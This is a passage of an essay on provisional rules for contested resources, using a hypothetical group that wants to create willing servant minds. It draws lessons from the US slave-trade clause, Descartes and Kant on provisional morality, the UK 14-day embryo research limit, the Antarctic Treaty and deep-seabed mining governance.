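Imports of enslaved people explain only part of the early increase. South Carolina reopened its trade at the end of 1803, and Charleston's customs house recorded about 39,000 Africans landed in the last four legal years. The fixed date gave buyers a reason to hurry, but so did the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, which opened new land to planters. The historian James McMillin estimates that about 170,000 Africans arrived between 1783 and 1810. Even if all of them had come after 1790, they would account for only about a third of the increase of 494,000 between 1790 and 1810, not counting the children they had.

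After 1808 nearly all the growth in the enslaved population came from births. In *The Suppression of the African Slave-Trade* (1896), W. E. B. Du Bois put the number of people smuggled in later at about 250,000, and more recent estimates are around 50,000 or lower. Either figure is small beside an increase of 2.8 million. Deaths usually outnumbered births in the Caribbean sugar colonies, but the enslaved population of the United States grew by about 2.4 percent a year without imports. The cotton gin, invented in 1793, made cotton profitable across the interior of the South. Slaveholders moved roughly a million people there from older states such as Virginia and Maryland, and sold many of them away from their families. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina had predicted at the convention that Virginia would profit from an import ban because its slaves would rise in value.

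Slaveholders' political power also grew. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population in allotting House seats and presidential electors, so each child born into slavery slightly increased the owners' political power. Emancipation became more expensive. The economic historian Roger Ransom estimates that the market value of all enslaved people rose from about $300 million in 1805 to close to $3 billion in 1860. Buying their freedom that year would have cost nearly fifty years of federal spending. Slavery ended only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

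Historians disagree about whether the postponement helped or hindered abolition. Du Bois thought the founders had made a disastrous bargain in the hope that slavery would fade away. He concluded that nations ought "to do things at the very moment when they ought to be done". Paul Finkelman, in *Slavery and the Founders* (1996), treats the clause as a major concession to slaveholders and doubts that the Deep South would have refused to join the union.

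Sean Wilentz argues in *No Property in Man* (2018) that the clause was a defeat for slaveholders from the Deep South, who had wanted the slave trade protected forever but had to accept that Congress could end it. William Freehling argues that without the ban, planters could have bought Africans cheaply on the scale of Cuba or Brazil. In his account, they had to buy enslaved people from the older states instead, so slavery declined near the border with the North, and several border states later stayed loyal to the Union.

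People disagree about the clause partly because they compare it with different alternatives. It was a gain for abolition compared with permanent protection, but compared with a ban in 1788, it deprived at least the 39,000 people landed at Charleston of their freedom, and probably many more. Nobody can know whether a ban was possible in 1788, since that depends on whether South Carolina and Georgia were bluffing. An earlier import ban would not have stopped slavery from growing, though, because it would not have affected births, new land or seats in Congress.

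The clause also let slaveholders carry on and postponed only one decision about them, whereas under a true hold nobody would have used the disputed share in the meantime. Lincoln said in 1854 that the framers had treated slavery like a cancer that a patient "dares not cut out at once, lest he bleed to death". But the country let slavery grow while it waited, and ending it became far more dangerous. The judges of a value system would make the same mistake if they postponed deciding whether to give the servant-makers new galaxies but left them free to make servants in the one they already had.

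### The price of an empty galaxy

A true hold leaves the share unused, and on some views this waste is enormous. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, imagines people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If each of its roughly 10¹³ stars could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century of delay would then forgo about 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion every second. If people could run human minds on computers powered by those stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

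Despite numbers like these, Bostrom argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care much more about whether settlement happens at all than about how soon. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause would last years or decades. He estimates that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

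Ord measures a different loss, the galaxies that become unreachable while people wait. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so some distant galaxies that a spacecraft could reach if it left today will be out of reach next year. The radius of the reachable region, about 16.5 billion light years, shrinks by about one light year annually, which reduces the region's volume by roughly one part in 5 billion. The region contains some 20 billion galaxies, so about three become unreachable each year. After a million years, 0.02 percent of them would be out of reach, and after a billion years about 20 percent. The proportions are nearly the same for slower spacecraft, down to 2 percent of the speed of light. These figures assume that the standard model of cosmology is right about the accelerating expansion, which Ord notes is not settled science.

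Ord (2020) argued in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters, and that it gives no reason to rush. Each year of delay would make up for the loss if it improved what people later did in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

The risk of breakout matters far more than the loss from receding galaxies. A hundred-year hold loses one part in 50 million of the share. In the model, where a good use of the share is worth 100 units, that is two millionths of a unit, while each percentage point of breakout risk removes 0.86 units. The two losses would be equal only if the chance of breakout over the whole century were about one in 40 million. The model subtracted 1 unit for the wait, but it would take about 50 million years to lose that much to receding galaxies.

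These figures hold only if everybody waits. If one group launches its probes while the others deliberate, the others may lose everything it reaches first, which could be most galaxies. MacAskill therefore proposes delaying large claims in space for all parties at once, by treaty or by a norm that takes effect when, for example, the space economy reaches 1 percent of Earth's.

Delay is worse on some moral views. Bostrom considers people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. They would not count the trillions of potential lives in his argument as a loss, but they would want technology to arrive in time to save people alive today, some of whom might then live long enough to enjoy the resources of space. For them, a century's delay in medicine would be a catastrophe. However, a hold on using distant galaxies need not slow medicine, and even light takes 2.5 million years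 to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

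## Interim rules: how to act before the moral question is settled

A hold keeps everyone out of the disputed galaxies, but it does not settle how the groups should treat each other while they wait. The servant-makers already own land and machines, and they may already have servants. The other groups have to decide this year what to allow, before anyone knows whether willing servitude is wrong.

### Somewhere to live during the building work

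René Descartes described the same difficulty in his own life in *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He planned to throw out all his opinions and readmit only those that survived examination. He compared this to pulling down a house to rebuild it, when the owner needs somewhere else to live during the work. He therefore adopted a provisional moral code of "three or four maxims".

Under his provisional moral code, Descartes would obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion of his childhood, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the most sensible people around him, going more by what they did than by what they said. Once he had adopted an opinion, however doubtful, he would act on it as firmly as if it were certain. He would try to change his desires rather than the world. Finally, he would spend his life improving his reason. The rest of the code depended on this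 resolution, because he would not have settled for other people's opinions if he had not meant to examine them later.

Descartes defended firmness by imagining travellers lost in a forest. They should walk in a straight line, even in a direction picked by chance, rather than wander or, worse, stay where they are, because they will at least come out somewhere, which is probably better than the middle of the forest. The comparison suits decisions that cannot wait, such as what to do about servants who already exist. It is a weaker argument against a hold, even though a hold is a decision to stay put, because the travellers are in trouble until they get out, whereas leaving galaxies empty for a century would lose about one part in 50 million of them.

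He argued for moderation on the grounds that, if he turned out to be wrong, he would be nearer the truth than if he had chosen one extreme when the other was right. Suppose judges can allow any amount of a disputed practice from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and each extreme has an even chance of being right. If the damage is proportional to the size of the mistake, allowing half does 0.5 units of damage on average, the same as either extreme, so moderation only removes the worst case. If the damage grows with the square of the mistake, allowing half does 0.25 units, while either extreme still does 0.5 on average. Neither calculation helps with a practice that is intolerable in any amount, so letting a cruel creed torture people in half of its galaxy would not be a sensible middle position.

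Descartes also wrote his provisional moral code only for himself. If he guessed wrong, much of the harm fell on him, while judges who guess wrong harm others. Judges who copied the sensible people around them would usually copy the majority's abhorrence too.

### Leaving room for a better settlement

Immanuel Kant worked out a provisional standard for whole societies. As Elisabeth Ellis (2006) explains in *Citizenship and Property Rights*, he held that people can have conclusive rights only under a just government resting on the common will, and that provisional right applies until such a government exists. Until then, a farmer still holds his field rightfully if he does so in a way that prepares for a just order. Ellis argues that every existing state falls short of Kant's ideal, so all actual property rights are provisional. Messina agrees in *Political Obligations and Provisional Rights*.

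Kant wanted people to respect existing holdings during a political transition, even though he did not think the owners had any original title. He thought sudden upheaval would make a just order harder to reach. Ellis notes that this claim about upheaval is a factual one, which could be true in one country and false in another.

Ellis gives Kant's general rule as "always leave open the possibility of entering into a rightful condition". In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant used an early version of this idea to sort state practices he considered wrong by whether they prevent a better settlement later. He thought states must immediately stop signing peace treaties while secretly preparing for war, interfering by force in other countries, and using assassins, because these practices destroy the trust that a later peace would need. They may give up standing armies and borrowing for war more gradually.

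Ellis made this the centre of her book *Kant's Politics*. In *Redefining Kant's Legacy* (2006), Nicholas Tampio objects that she has not explained why people who reject Kant's account of morality should accept provisional right. The objection matters here because the groups dividing the future will not all be Kantians. But a group that fears being excluded may want the others to leave room for a change of mind, even if it does not share Kant's philosophy. A group that is powerful and certain of its views has less reason to agree.

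Kant made an exclusion that is hard to defend by his own rule. He limited full citizenship to people who did not depend on others for a living, which ruled out all women, apprentices and domestic servants. Ellis thinks he was trying to protect political judgment from the corrupting effects of dependence, and that he was wrong because nobody is fully independent. The people he excluded were well placed to point out this mistake.

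The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004), apply a similar idea to ordinary lawmaking. They want citizens to justify laws to one another with reasons that everyone can understand. Debate must at some point end in a decision that binds everyone for a time, but they argue that people must be able to challenge it later, because it may look mistaken in the light of later evidence and because the losing side is more likely to accept a decision that it has some chance of reversing. Challenge is useful even after an irreversible act. Critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq could not undo it, but they could still influence what the government did next.

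Not every question has to stay equally open. Gutmann and Thompson do not think each generation must argue about slavery again, because the case against it has withstood past challenges and nobody has reason to think it would fail now. Judges could treat the exclusion of a creed that endorses torture as settled in the same way, but the case against joyful servants has not yet passed such a test.

In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, conclusion*, Thompson and Gutmann add that people should always treat the work of a bioethics committee as provisional. One such committee wrote an interim rule that was later widely copied.

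### Counting to fourteen

In 1982, four years after the first IVF (in vitro fertilisation) baby was born, the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the committee chose to ask how it is right to treat an embryo and avoided the question of when a human life or a person begins.

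At a meeting on 9 November 1983, the sixteen members of the Warnock committee based their limit for embryo research on the primitive streak, a line of cells that forms in the embryo about two weeks after fertilisation (Sarah Franklin, *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, 2019). Its appearance is thought to mark the start of one definite individual, since an earlier embryo can still split into twins. The committee also considered when an embryo might begin to feel pain. It did not believe that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on the fourteenth day. Warnock admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but she wanted a limit that inspectors could enforce, and said that "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge, *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

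The committee's 1984 report did not satisfy everybody. A majority thought that research should continue under strict controls. The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human* quotes its recommendation that researchers should need a licence and that unauthorised use of an embryo should be a crime. Parliament passed the limit into law in 1990, requiring researchers to stop after 14 days, or when the primitive streak appears if that is sooner. According to Cavaliere's *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (2017), more than a dozen countries had the same limit in law by that year.

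For 26 years the law stopped almost nobody, because scientists could not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for more than about a week. In 2016 teams at Cambridge and Rockefeller universities reported growing embryos until the rule required them to stop and destroy them. The rule now prevents scientists from studying the following two weeks, when organs begin to form, which they hope would help them understand miscarriage and conditions such as spina bifida. From about day 28 they can study tissue that women have donated after a miscarriage or abortion, although supplies are limited.

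The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines are influential but have no legal force, had told its members to follow the 14-day limit. In 2021 it relaxed that advice and supported case-by-case review of proposals to exceed it, where national law allows. The Health Council of the Netherlands later recommended a limit of 28 days, as Bristows reports in *Human embryo research*. In November 2024 Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended letting researchers apply to continue for up to 28 days, one project at a time, as BioNews reports in *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

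Only Parliament can change the law. In July 2025 a health minister, Baroness Merron, said in reply to a question that her department had no current plans to change it (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). In December 2026 the Nuffield Council, an independent ethics body, went further than the regulator and recommended a 30-day limit, after public discussions that included a citizens' summit of 110 people.

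People disagree about whether this is learning or giving way. Some opponents have long predicted that each extension would make the next one harder to resist. The Nuffield Council's briefing presents an opposing view, which it attributes to Sarah Chan's *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (2018), that the limit works like a fence where people stop, look at what has changed, and decide whether to go on. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at Oslo, is more sceptical in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body recommending extension*. She points out that scientists accepted the limit when it did not restrict their work and began asking for a longer one when it did, and that the public heard about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain.

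Smajdor is right about the timing, but lawmakers have kept the limit for the ten years since it began to bind, the last two against their own regulator's advice. Her point is also a reason to make an interim rule early. Nobody can reach another galaxy today, so nobody would have to give up anything soon by agreeing to wait. Agreement will be much harder once someone has a fleet ready.

The same history gives little support to the hope that waiting settles moral questions. Science has changed a great deal since 1984, and public opinion may have too. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people in Britain, 48 percent favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19 percent wanted to keep it at 14, and 10 percent wanted to ban embryo research. But the Nuffield Council's 2025 briefing still describes people who think an embryo has full moral status from conception, people who think it has none, and people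 who think its status grows as it develops. In the model of a hold, this persistent disagreement means a lower chance that the inquiry will recognise an acceptable view.

### Four rules for the meantime

The Warnock committee regulated what laboratories did and left people free to think what they liked about embryos. Judges of a value system could likewise forbid acts before they forbid beliefs, since outsiders can often see what people do but can only guess what they believe. Judges could ban the building of torture chambers without finding out whether the builders enjoy cruelty or are bluffing for payment. People who hold the condemned belief could also go on arguing for it, as Gutmann and Thompson would want.

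This rule fails where nobody can see or stop the act. If the servant-makers settled more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe, nobody here could ever learn what they did there. Judges would have to forbid some earlier act, such as launching the spacecraft. But other groups launch spacecraft too, and stopping only the servant-makers would amount to penalising them for their beliefs. An interim ban on launches therefore has to cover every group, just as the 14-day limit covers every laboratory.

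Judges should also prefer measures they can undo, considering a rule's effects as well as the rule itself. Parliament can change the 14-day limit in any session, but no laboratory can restore a destroyed embryo. Similarly, judges could withdraw permission to make servants at any time, but any servants already made would still exist. When every choice has some permanent effect, it is more useful to ask Kant's question of which choice leaves people better able to reach a fair settlement later.

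Under a rule based on Kant's respect for existing holdings, the servant-makers would keep the land and money they already have but get no new galaxies until the inquiry ended. This gives them a reason to keep the peace. Suppose they value their holdings at 100 units. If they revolt, they have a one in ten chance of winning 500 units, and otherwise they lose everything. The revolt is worth 50 units on average, so they would revolt if they were about to lose their holdings, but not if they could keep them.

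The calculation changes if the servant-makers care only about servants, because holdings that they cannot use for servants are worth nothing to them. If a favourable verdict would also give them 500 units, they will wait peacefully only if they think the inquiry is more likely to succeed than a revolt, which here has a one in ten chance. So a hearing that everyone knows to be a formality would not be enough.

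Containment must also limit growth. American slaveholders kept the people they had enslaved after 1788, and an enslaved population growing by 2.4 percent a year through births increases by about 60 percent in twenty years. A group's holdings also cannot include other minds. Kant held that property is a relation among persons, who must all be able to be free under the same laws, so respecting the servant-makers' land does not mean accepting their ownership of the servants.

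The last rule sets the burden of proof by the harm at stake. Let q be the probability that an act is wrong, H the harm if judges permit it and it is wrong, and B the loss if they forbid it and it is harmless. Forbidding is better when qH is greater than (1 − q)B, which is the same as

q > B / (B + H).

If permitting a wrong act is as bad as forbidding an acceptable one, judges should forbid an act only if they think it more likely wrong than not. If permitting a wrong act is nine times as bad, they should forbid it whenever the probability that it is wrong is above 10 percent.

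People can abuse this rule by claiming that something would do unlimited harm, since any probability above zero would then justify a ban. Gutmann and Thompson's demand for reasons that others can understand offers some protection, because a group could not get a ban by reporting that its god had forbidden the practice. But honest people also make claims of enormous harm and can give reasons for them, and judges cannot use the formula to decide which claims to believe.

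### The servants in the meantime

Under these rules the servant-makers could publish their designs, recruit supporters and argue their case. They would keep their land and money, but the galaxies they had asked for would stay empty. They could not make servants in large numbers, because creating a servant cannot be undone and a billion of them would be a voting bloc.

Kant's way of sorting wrongs helps with servants who already exist. Practices such as designing minds that cannot reconsider their love of service, or sending them where nobody can check on them, would have to stop at once because they prevent a better settlement. Employing the existing servants could continue for a time, provided they could leave. Ending it overnight would hurt the servants, who love their work, and Petersen thinks their makers would owe them something to do.

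A small exception might be worth making. The Warnock committee allowed some research under licence, up to a limit that anyone could check, and judges could likewise license a few hundred servants. The makers would have to leave the servants free to question their purpose, as Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend, and observers would record how many still wanted to serve after years of reflection. The number of servants would be easy to verify, whereas people would keep arguing about what a rule against "disrespectful" design prohibits.

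The experiment would not settle everything. If most of the servants came to resent their work, Petersen would agree that nobody should make them continue. But Bales would object even if they all stayed happy, because the makers would still be imposing their will on other agents. On his view, the experimenters would themselves commit a few hundred wrongs. The 14-day rule has the same drawback for anyone who thinks an embryo has full moral status from conception.

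The burden-of-proof formula shows why judges who are far from sure that making servants is wrong might still forbid mass production for now. As in the earlier model, suppose that making servants does 100 units of harm if it is wrong and 100 units of good if it is not, and that a delay loses 1 unit of good. Then H is 100 and B is only 1, because the makers can do later what they are forbidden to do now. Judges should therefore forbid mass production for now if they see even a 1 percent chance that making servants is wrong.

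### Temporary rules that stay

That figure depends on the ban being temporary. If it became permanent, the makers would lose the whole 100 units as well as the cost of the delay. A 10 percent chance of this raises B to 11, and the judges then need to be about ten times as sure.

| Chance that the temporary ban becomes permanent | Probability of wrongness needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
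| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 100% | 50% |

The bottom row shows an ordinary final exclusion. A judge who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that willing servitude is wrong should support an interim ban if she is confident it will end, and oppose it if she thinks it will probably be permanent. Two people with the same moral views could therefore disagree about the ban because one has more trust in the institutions to end it.

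Interim rules tend to last because people plan around them and because changing them takes more effort than leaving them alone. Descartes' advice to act on doubtful opinions as if they were certain makes this worse, because someone who does so for years may forget that the opinions were ever in doubt. He protected himself by continuing to examine his opinions, but nine years still passed before he reached any firm conclusions on the questions that divided the learned. A government has no single mind that can act firmly while it doubts, so it needs some people to enforce the rule and others to question it.

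British embryo policy has some of this division. The Nuffield Council can question the limit without having to enforce it, and the HFEA, which enforces it, has also asked for a longer one. But nothing forces Parliament to respond. The government had not formally answered the HFEA's 2023 proposals for reforming the law when PoliticsHome reported on them. An expiry date would have required a vote, though such dates also have problems.

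The 14-day limit is only one case, so it cannot show how often temporary rules become permanent, and it may yet prove too easy to change. If Parliament accepts 30 days, people who see embryos as persons will say that the limit was firm only until somebody wanted to cross it. Judges holding back a galaxy face both risks, because the servant-makers lose if the ban never ends, and the other groups lose if it ends under pressure, whatever the inquiry finds.

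### Who pays for the wait

The burden of caution seldom falls on those being cautious. When Kant let princes phase out their standing armies gradually, soldiers had to keep serving in them. Under the 14-day rule, people who believe that embryos are persons see laboratories destroying persons, while couples who have lost pregnancies may be waiting for knowledge that the law delays. Smajdor thinks the promised treatments are highly speculative, but many people want the limit changed because of them.

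Gutmann and Thompson expect people who lose a decision to accept it more readily if they might reverse it one day. But the chance of reversal only comforts those who will live long enough to argue for it. If an interim rule tolerates a practice that is already hurting someone, a later ruling in the victim's favour may come too late. So interim rules should forbid a creed's cruelty from the start, even while judges study the rest of what it teaches.

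With the servants, an interim ban puts the burden on the makers, because the servants who would have suffered any wrong do not exist yet. If the inquiry finds in the makers' favour, the judges could compensate them for the delay by increasing their share. But the judges could not compensate a servant who had lived and died in a condition later recognised as wrong. This favours the ban, although someone who thinks it good to create happy lives would object that each year of the ban also prevents a great many of them.

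Unless medicine improves a great deal, all the makers who first asked for the galaxy might die during a hundred-year hold without getting an answer, and giving their successors a larger share would not make up for that. This is another reason to license the few hundred servants, which the makers could have within their lifetimes.

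## Freezing rival claims: Antarctica and the deep seabed

Governments have already tried to keep disputed resources undivided for decades. In Antarctica, they froze the rival claims of seven countries, and the freeze has held since 1961. On the deep seabed, most of them ruled out ownership and put off mining until they could agree on rules. Nobody has yet mined it commercially, but the United States may decide this month whether to let a company start.

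### Article IV, clause by clause

By the 1940s, Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom had each claimed part of Antarctica. The Argentine, Chilean and British claims overlap, and in 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing and recognised nobody else's claim, but reserved the right to make their own based on past exploration. Diplomats call this a "basis of claim", and according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*, the United States and Russia still maintain theirs.

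Scientists from twelve countries worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and in December 1959 their governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, which left open who owned which territory. The official British text, *The Antarctic Treaty* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1961), sets out the freeze in five rules in Article IV.

| Clause | Rule | Who needed it |
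|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Signing does not give up a claim already made | The seven claimants |
| 1(b) | Signing does not give up or weaken a basis of claim | Mainly the United States and the Soviet Union |
| 1(c) | Signing does not change a country's position on whether to recognise anyone else's claim | Countries that recognise no claims, and claimants whose claims overlap |
| 2, first sentence | Nothing done while the treaty is in force can create, support or weaken a claim | Countries that feared rivals would build more bases |
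| 2, second sentence | Nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one | Everyone who feared a land rush |

The first three rules meant that no country lost anything by signing, and the last two removed the reason to hurry to strengthen a claim. Under ordinary international law, a country can gain territory by governing it openly for a long time while its rivals stay silent. Without Article IV, Chile would have had a reason to build bases on land that Britain also claims, and Britain would have had to protest each one. Under the treaty, Chile can't strengthen its claim by building bases, so Britain loses nothing by staying silent. About 15 percent of the continent had no claimant in 1959 and still has none.

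Other parts of the treaty let people work in Antarctica without deciding whose land they are on. Inspectors and exchanged scientists answer only to the courts of their own country, wherever they are on the continent. The countries with a vote, called Consultative Parties, can send observers to any station at any time without asking permission. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Antarctic Treaty*, these countries carried out more than 50 inspections between 1961 and 2015.

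Joint decisions need the agreement of all 29 Consultative Parties, which are the twelve founders and later members that earned a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica. India and China gained votes this way in the 1980s. Malaysia, which had campaigned at the United Nations against the treaty as a rich countries' club, joined without a vote in 2011.

The freeze held even when two of the claimants, Britain and Argentina, went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. The fighting stayed north of 60 degrees south, where the treaty area begins, and both countries kept attending Antarctic meetings. The founders left rights on the high seas out of the freeze, under Article VI, so countries could keep fishing in the Southern Ocean. When countries became worried about the krill catch, they signed a separate convention in 1980 that manages fishing but still allows it.

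### How claimants keep their claims alive

Claimants still advertise their claims, even though Article IV makes this legally useless. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where in January 1978 she gave birth to Emilio Palma, the first person born on the continent. Chile responded with a birth at one of its own bases in 1984. Argentine law requires schools to use a map that shows the country's Antarctic sector at the same scale as the rest of the country. Several claimants issue postage stamps for their territories, and in 2012 Britain named part of its claim Queen Elizabeth Land, to which Argentina objected. The United States, which has made no claim, runs a station at the South Pole, where the claims converge.

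Some of these acts come close to breaking the rule against enlarging a claim. Norway had never fixed the southern limit of its sector, and in 2015 its government indicated that the claim could extend to the Pole. Norway could describe this as clarifying its claim rather than enlarging it, though a critic could disagree. Australia was more careful in 2004, when it sent a UN commission data on the seabed off its Antarctic territory to protect any rights it might have there, but asked the commission not to consider the data for the time being.

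These efforts make sense as insurance. If the treaty collapsed, a government could argue that Article IV had collapsed with it, and old maps, births and place names might then help its case. The efforts also please voters at home. They cost little, and a rivalry over stamps and place names does far less harm than a race to build bases.

### The mining ban does not expire in 2048

The Antarctic Treaty did not mention mining. In June 1988, after six years of negotiation, the Consultative Parties adopted a convention that would have allowed it under strict conditions. The convention could take effect only if every claimant joined. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced in May 1989 that Australia would not sign, and France soon took the same position. The parties then took less than a year to negotiate the Madrid Protocol of 1991,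 which bans all mineral resource activity except scientific research and took effect on 14 January 1998.

The ban has no end date, though many people believe it lasts fifty years and ends in 2048. The mistake comes from a clause that allows any Consultative Party to call a review conference once the Protocol has been in force for fifty years. No conference will happen unless a party calls one. Countries have been able to use a similar clause in the Antarctic Treaty itself since 1991, but according to the Norwegian Polar Institute, as of about 2016 none had done so or shown any wish to withdraw.

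Until 2048, lifting the ban takes the agreement of every Consultative Party. Article 25 of the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) sets out the rules for a later review conference. A majority of the parties would have to vote for the change, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that were Consultative Parties in 1991. Three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties, including all 26, would then have to ratify it. Binding rules on mining that protect every country's position under Article IV would also have to be in force. So although the vote becomes easier in 2048, any one of the 26 could still block the change by refusing to ratify it. They include all seven claimants, the United States, Russia and China.

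In 2048, countries do gain a way to leave the Protocol. If a conference adopts an amendment and it has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. Twenty of the 26 could therefore vote for mining, wait for Australia to refuse, and then leave one by one. Even if the conference met in 2048, no country could leave this way before 2053.

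In a 2023 declaration in Helsinki, the Consultative Parties warned against the myth that the mining ban expires. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* says the ban is still not immune to pressure, which is fair given the exit clause. *The Antarctic Treaty*, by ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups, argues that substantial changes are unlikely because the parties so often fail to reach consensus. This lack of consensus has also blocked measures that ASOC wants, such as new protected areas.

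The exception for research is a weak point because a survey of rocks under the ice looks much the same whether its purpose is science or oil. Inspectors who find a drilling rig cannot tell from it how geologists plan to use the data decades later. NTI reports that the United States and Australia have accused China of undeclared mineral exploration in Antarctica, although China says it opposes commercial extraction there.

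### A pause on the ocean floor

Lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie across the deep Pacific floor, especially in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the countries with the best technology would seize the seabed, and proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly adopted a moratorium resolution by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. It declared that, until an international regime existed, states and companies were bound not to exploit the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and that nobody should recognise any claim to it.

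The resolution was broader than Article IV because it covered use as well as ownership. But it had no binding force, and the United States and most other industrial countries had voted against it. Companies kept exploring, and in 1974 an American firm, Deepsea Ventures, announced a claim to a large mining site in the Pacific. The US government declined to recognise it. Several consortia tested equipment during the 1970s and then gave up, largely because metal prices were too low to justify the cost. The early pause is therefore weak evidence of whether the resolution could have stopped a profitable mine.

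The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) made the idea binding on its members. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the international seabed. Mining there must benefit humankind as a whole, and states must share the proceeds fairly. The International Seabed Authority controls access.

The Convention also created something close to a held share. A company from a rich country that wants a site must usually propose an area big enough for two mines of equal value. The Authority gives the company one half and reserves the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority is meant to run one day. The company has a reason to divide the area fairly because it does not know which half it will get.

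President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, objecting among other things to compulsory transfers of technology and limits on production. Governments rewrote the mining rules in a 1994 agreement to bring in the industrial countries. They dropped the provisions Reagan had objected to and gave groups of countries with shared interests the power to block decisions in the International Seabed Authority's 36-member Council. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the agreement, but its Senate has never voted on ratification.

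### The two-year rule

The 1994 agreement contains a safeguard for countries that feared endless delay. If a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract asks for the rules to be finished, the Council must adopt them within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and somebody applies, it must still consider the application and decide whether to approve it provisionally.

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, used this rule in June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The two years ended in July 2023 without a mining code. The Council said nobody should mine without one and set a new target of 2025, which it also missed. Members never agreed on what "consider" obliged them to do, and no company tested this by applying.

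This uncertainty mattered because the voting rules make it much easier for a country that opposes mining to block the mining code than to block a mine. The Council can adopt the code only by consensus, so a few countries can delay it indefinitely. But once the Authority's technical commission has recommended a mine, the mine is approved unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in each of its voting groups, votes against it.

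The code was still unfinished after the Council and the Assembly met in July 2026, and the Council's next session is in March 2027. By the end of the July meetings, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause. Hutchins (2026), in *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again*, had reported 43 a few days earlier. The 46 include Brazil, France, Germany and Fiji, and make up more than a quarter of the Authority's members. The President of Palau told the Assembly that wisdom demands patience where harm may be irreversible. Nauru (Naoero in the meeting record) replied that a moratorium has no basis in the Convention and complained that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one".

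Delay has also slowed the research that is supposed to justify it. The chair of the technical commission told the Council that many companies with exploration contracts were spending much less than they had promised and blamed the lack of mining rules. These companies collect much of the data on deep-sea life that the Authority needs to set environmental limits. A government can then cite the missing data as a reason to extend the pause, which makes companies even less willing to collect it. In Antarctica, by contrast, countries have an incentive to do research, because a country that wants a vote has to pay for it.

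### The American route

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The Metals Company had planned to apply to the Authority, but turned to the US government instead. It did so through an American subsidiary, while two other subsidiaries kept their exploration contracts with the Authority (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

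The legal basis is the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which allowed no commercial mining before 1988. Congress passed it as an interim programme to last until the United States joined a law of the sea treaty, but 46 years later it has become a rival system to that treaty.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles the applications. It certified The Metals Company's exploration application, and on 30 September 2026 conservation groups sued, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a permit for commercial recovery (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed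 Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). A second company's exploration application has passed an early stage of review (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

The United States argues that the Convention's mining rules are a contract that binds only the countries that joined it, and that other countries keep the older freedom of the high seas. It also told the Assembly that excessive delay has its own risks. France and many other members regard any mining outside the Authority as illegal. No court has ruled on the question, and the Authority's members cannot easily bring the United States before one without its consent.

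The Authority does have some power over the company, because it can suspend or end contracts. Its Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, and two of The Metals Company's subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal. On 18 July 2026 the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to explain its questions properly and follow due process. The Council then extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract, and several members stressed that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace warned that companies could take the lack of a penalty as permission. It also told the Council that data collected under the Authority's contract had gone into the American application.

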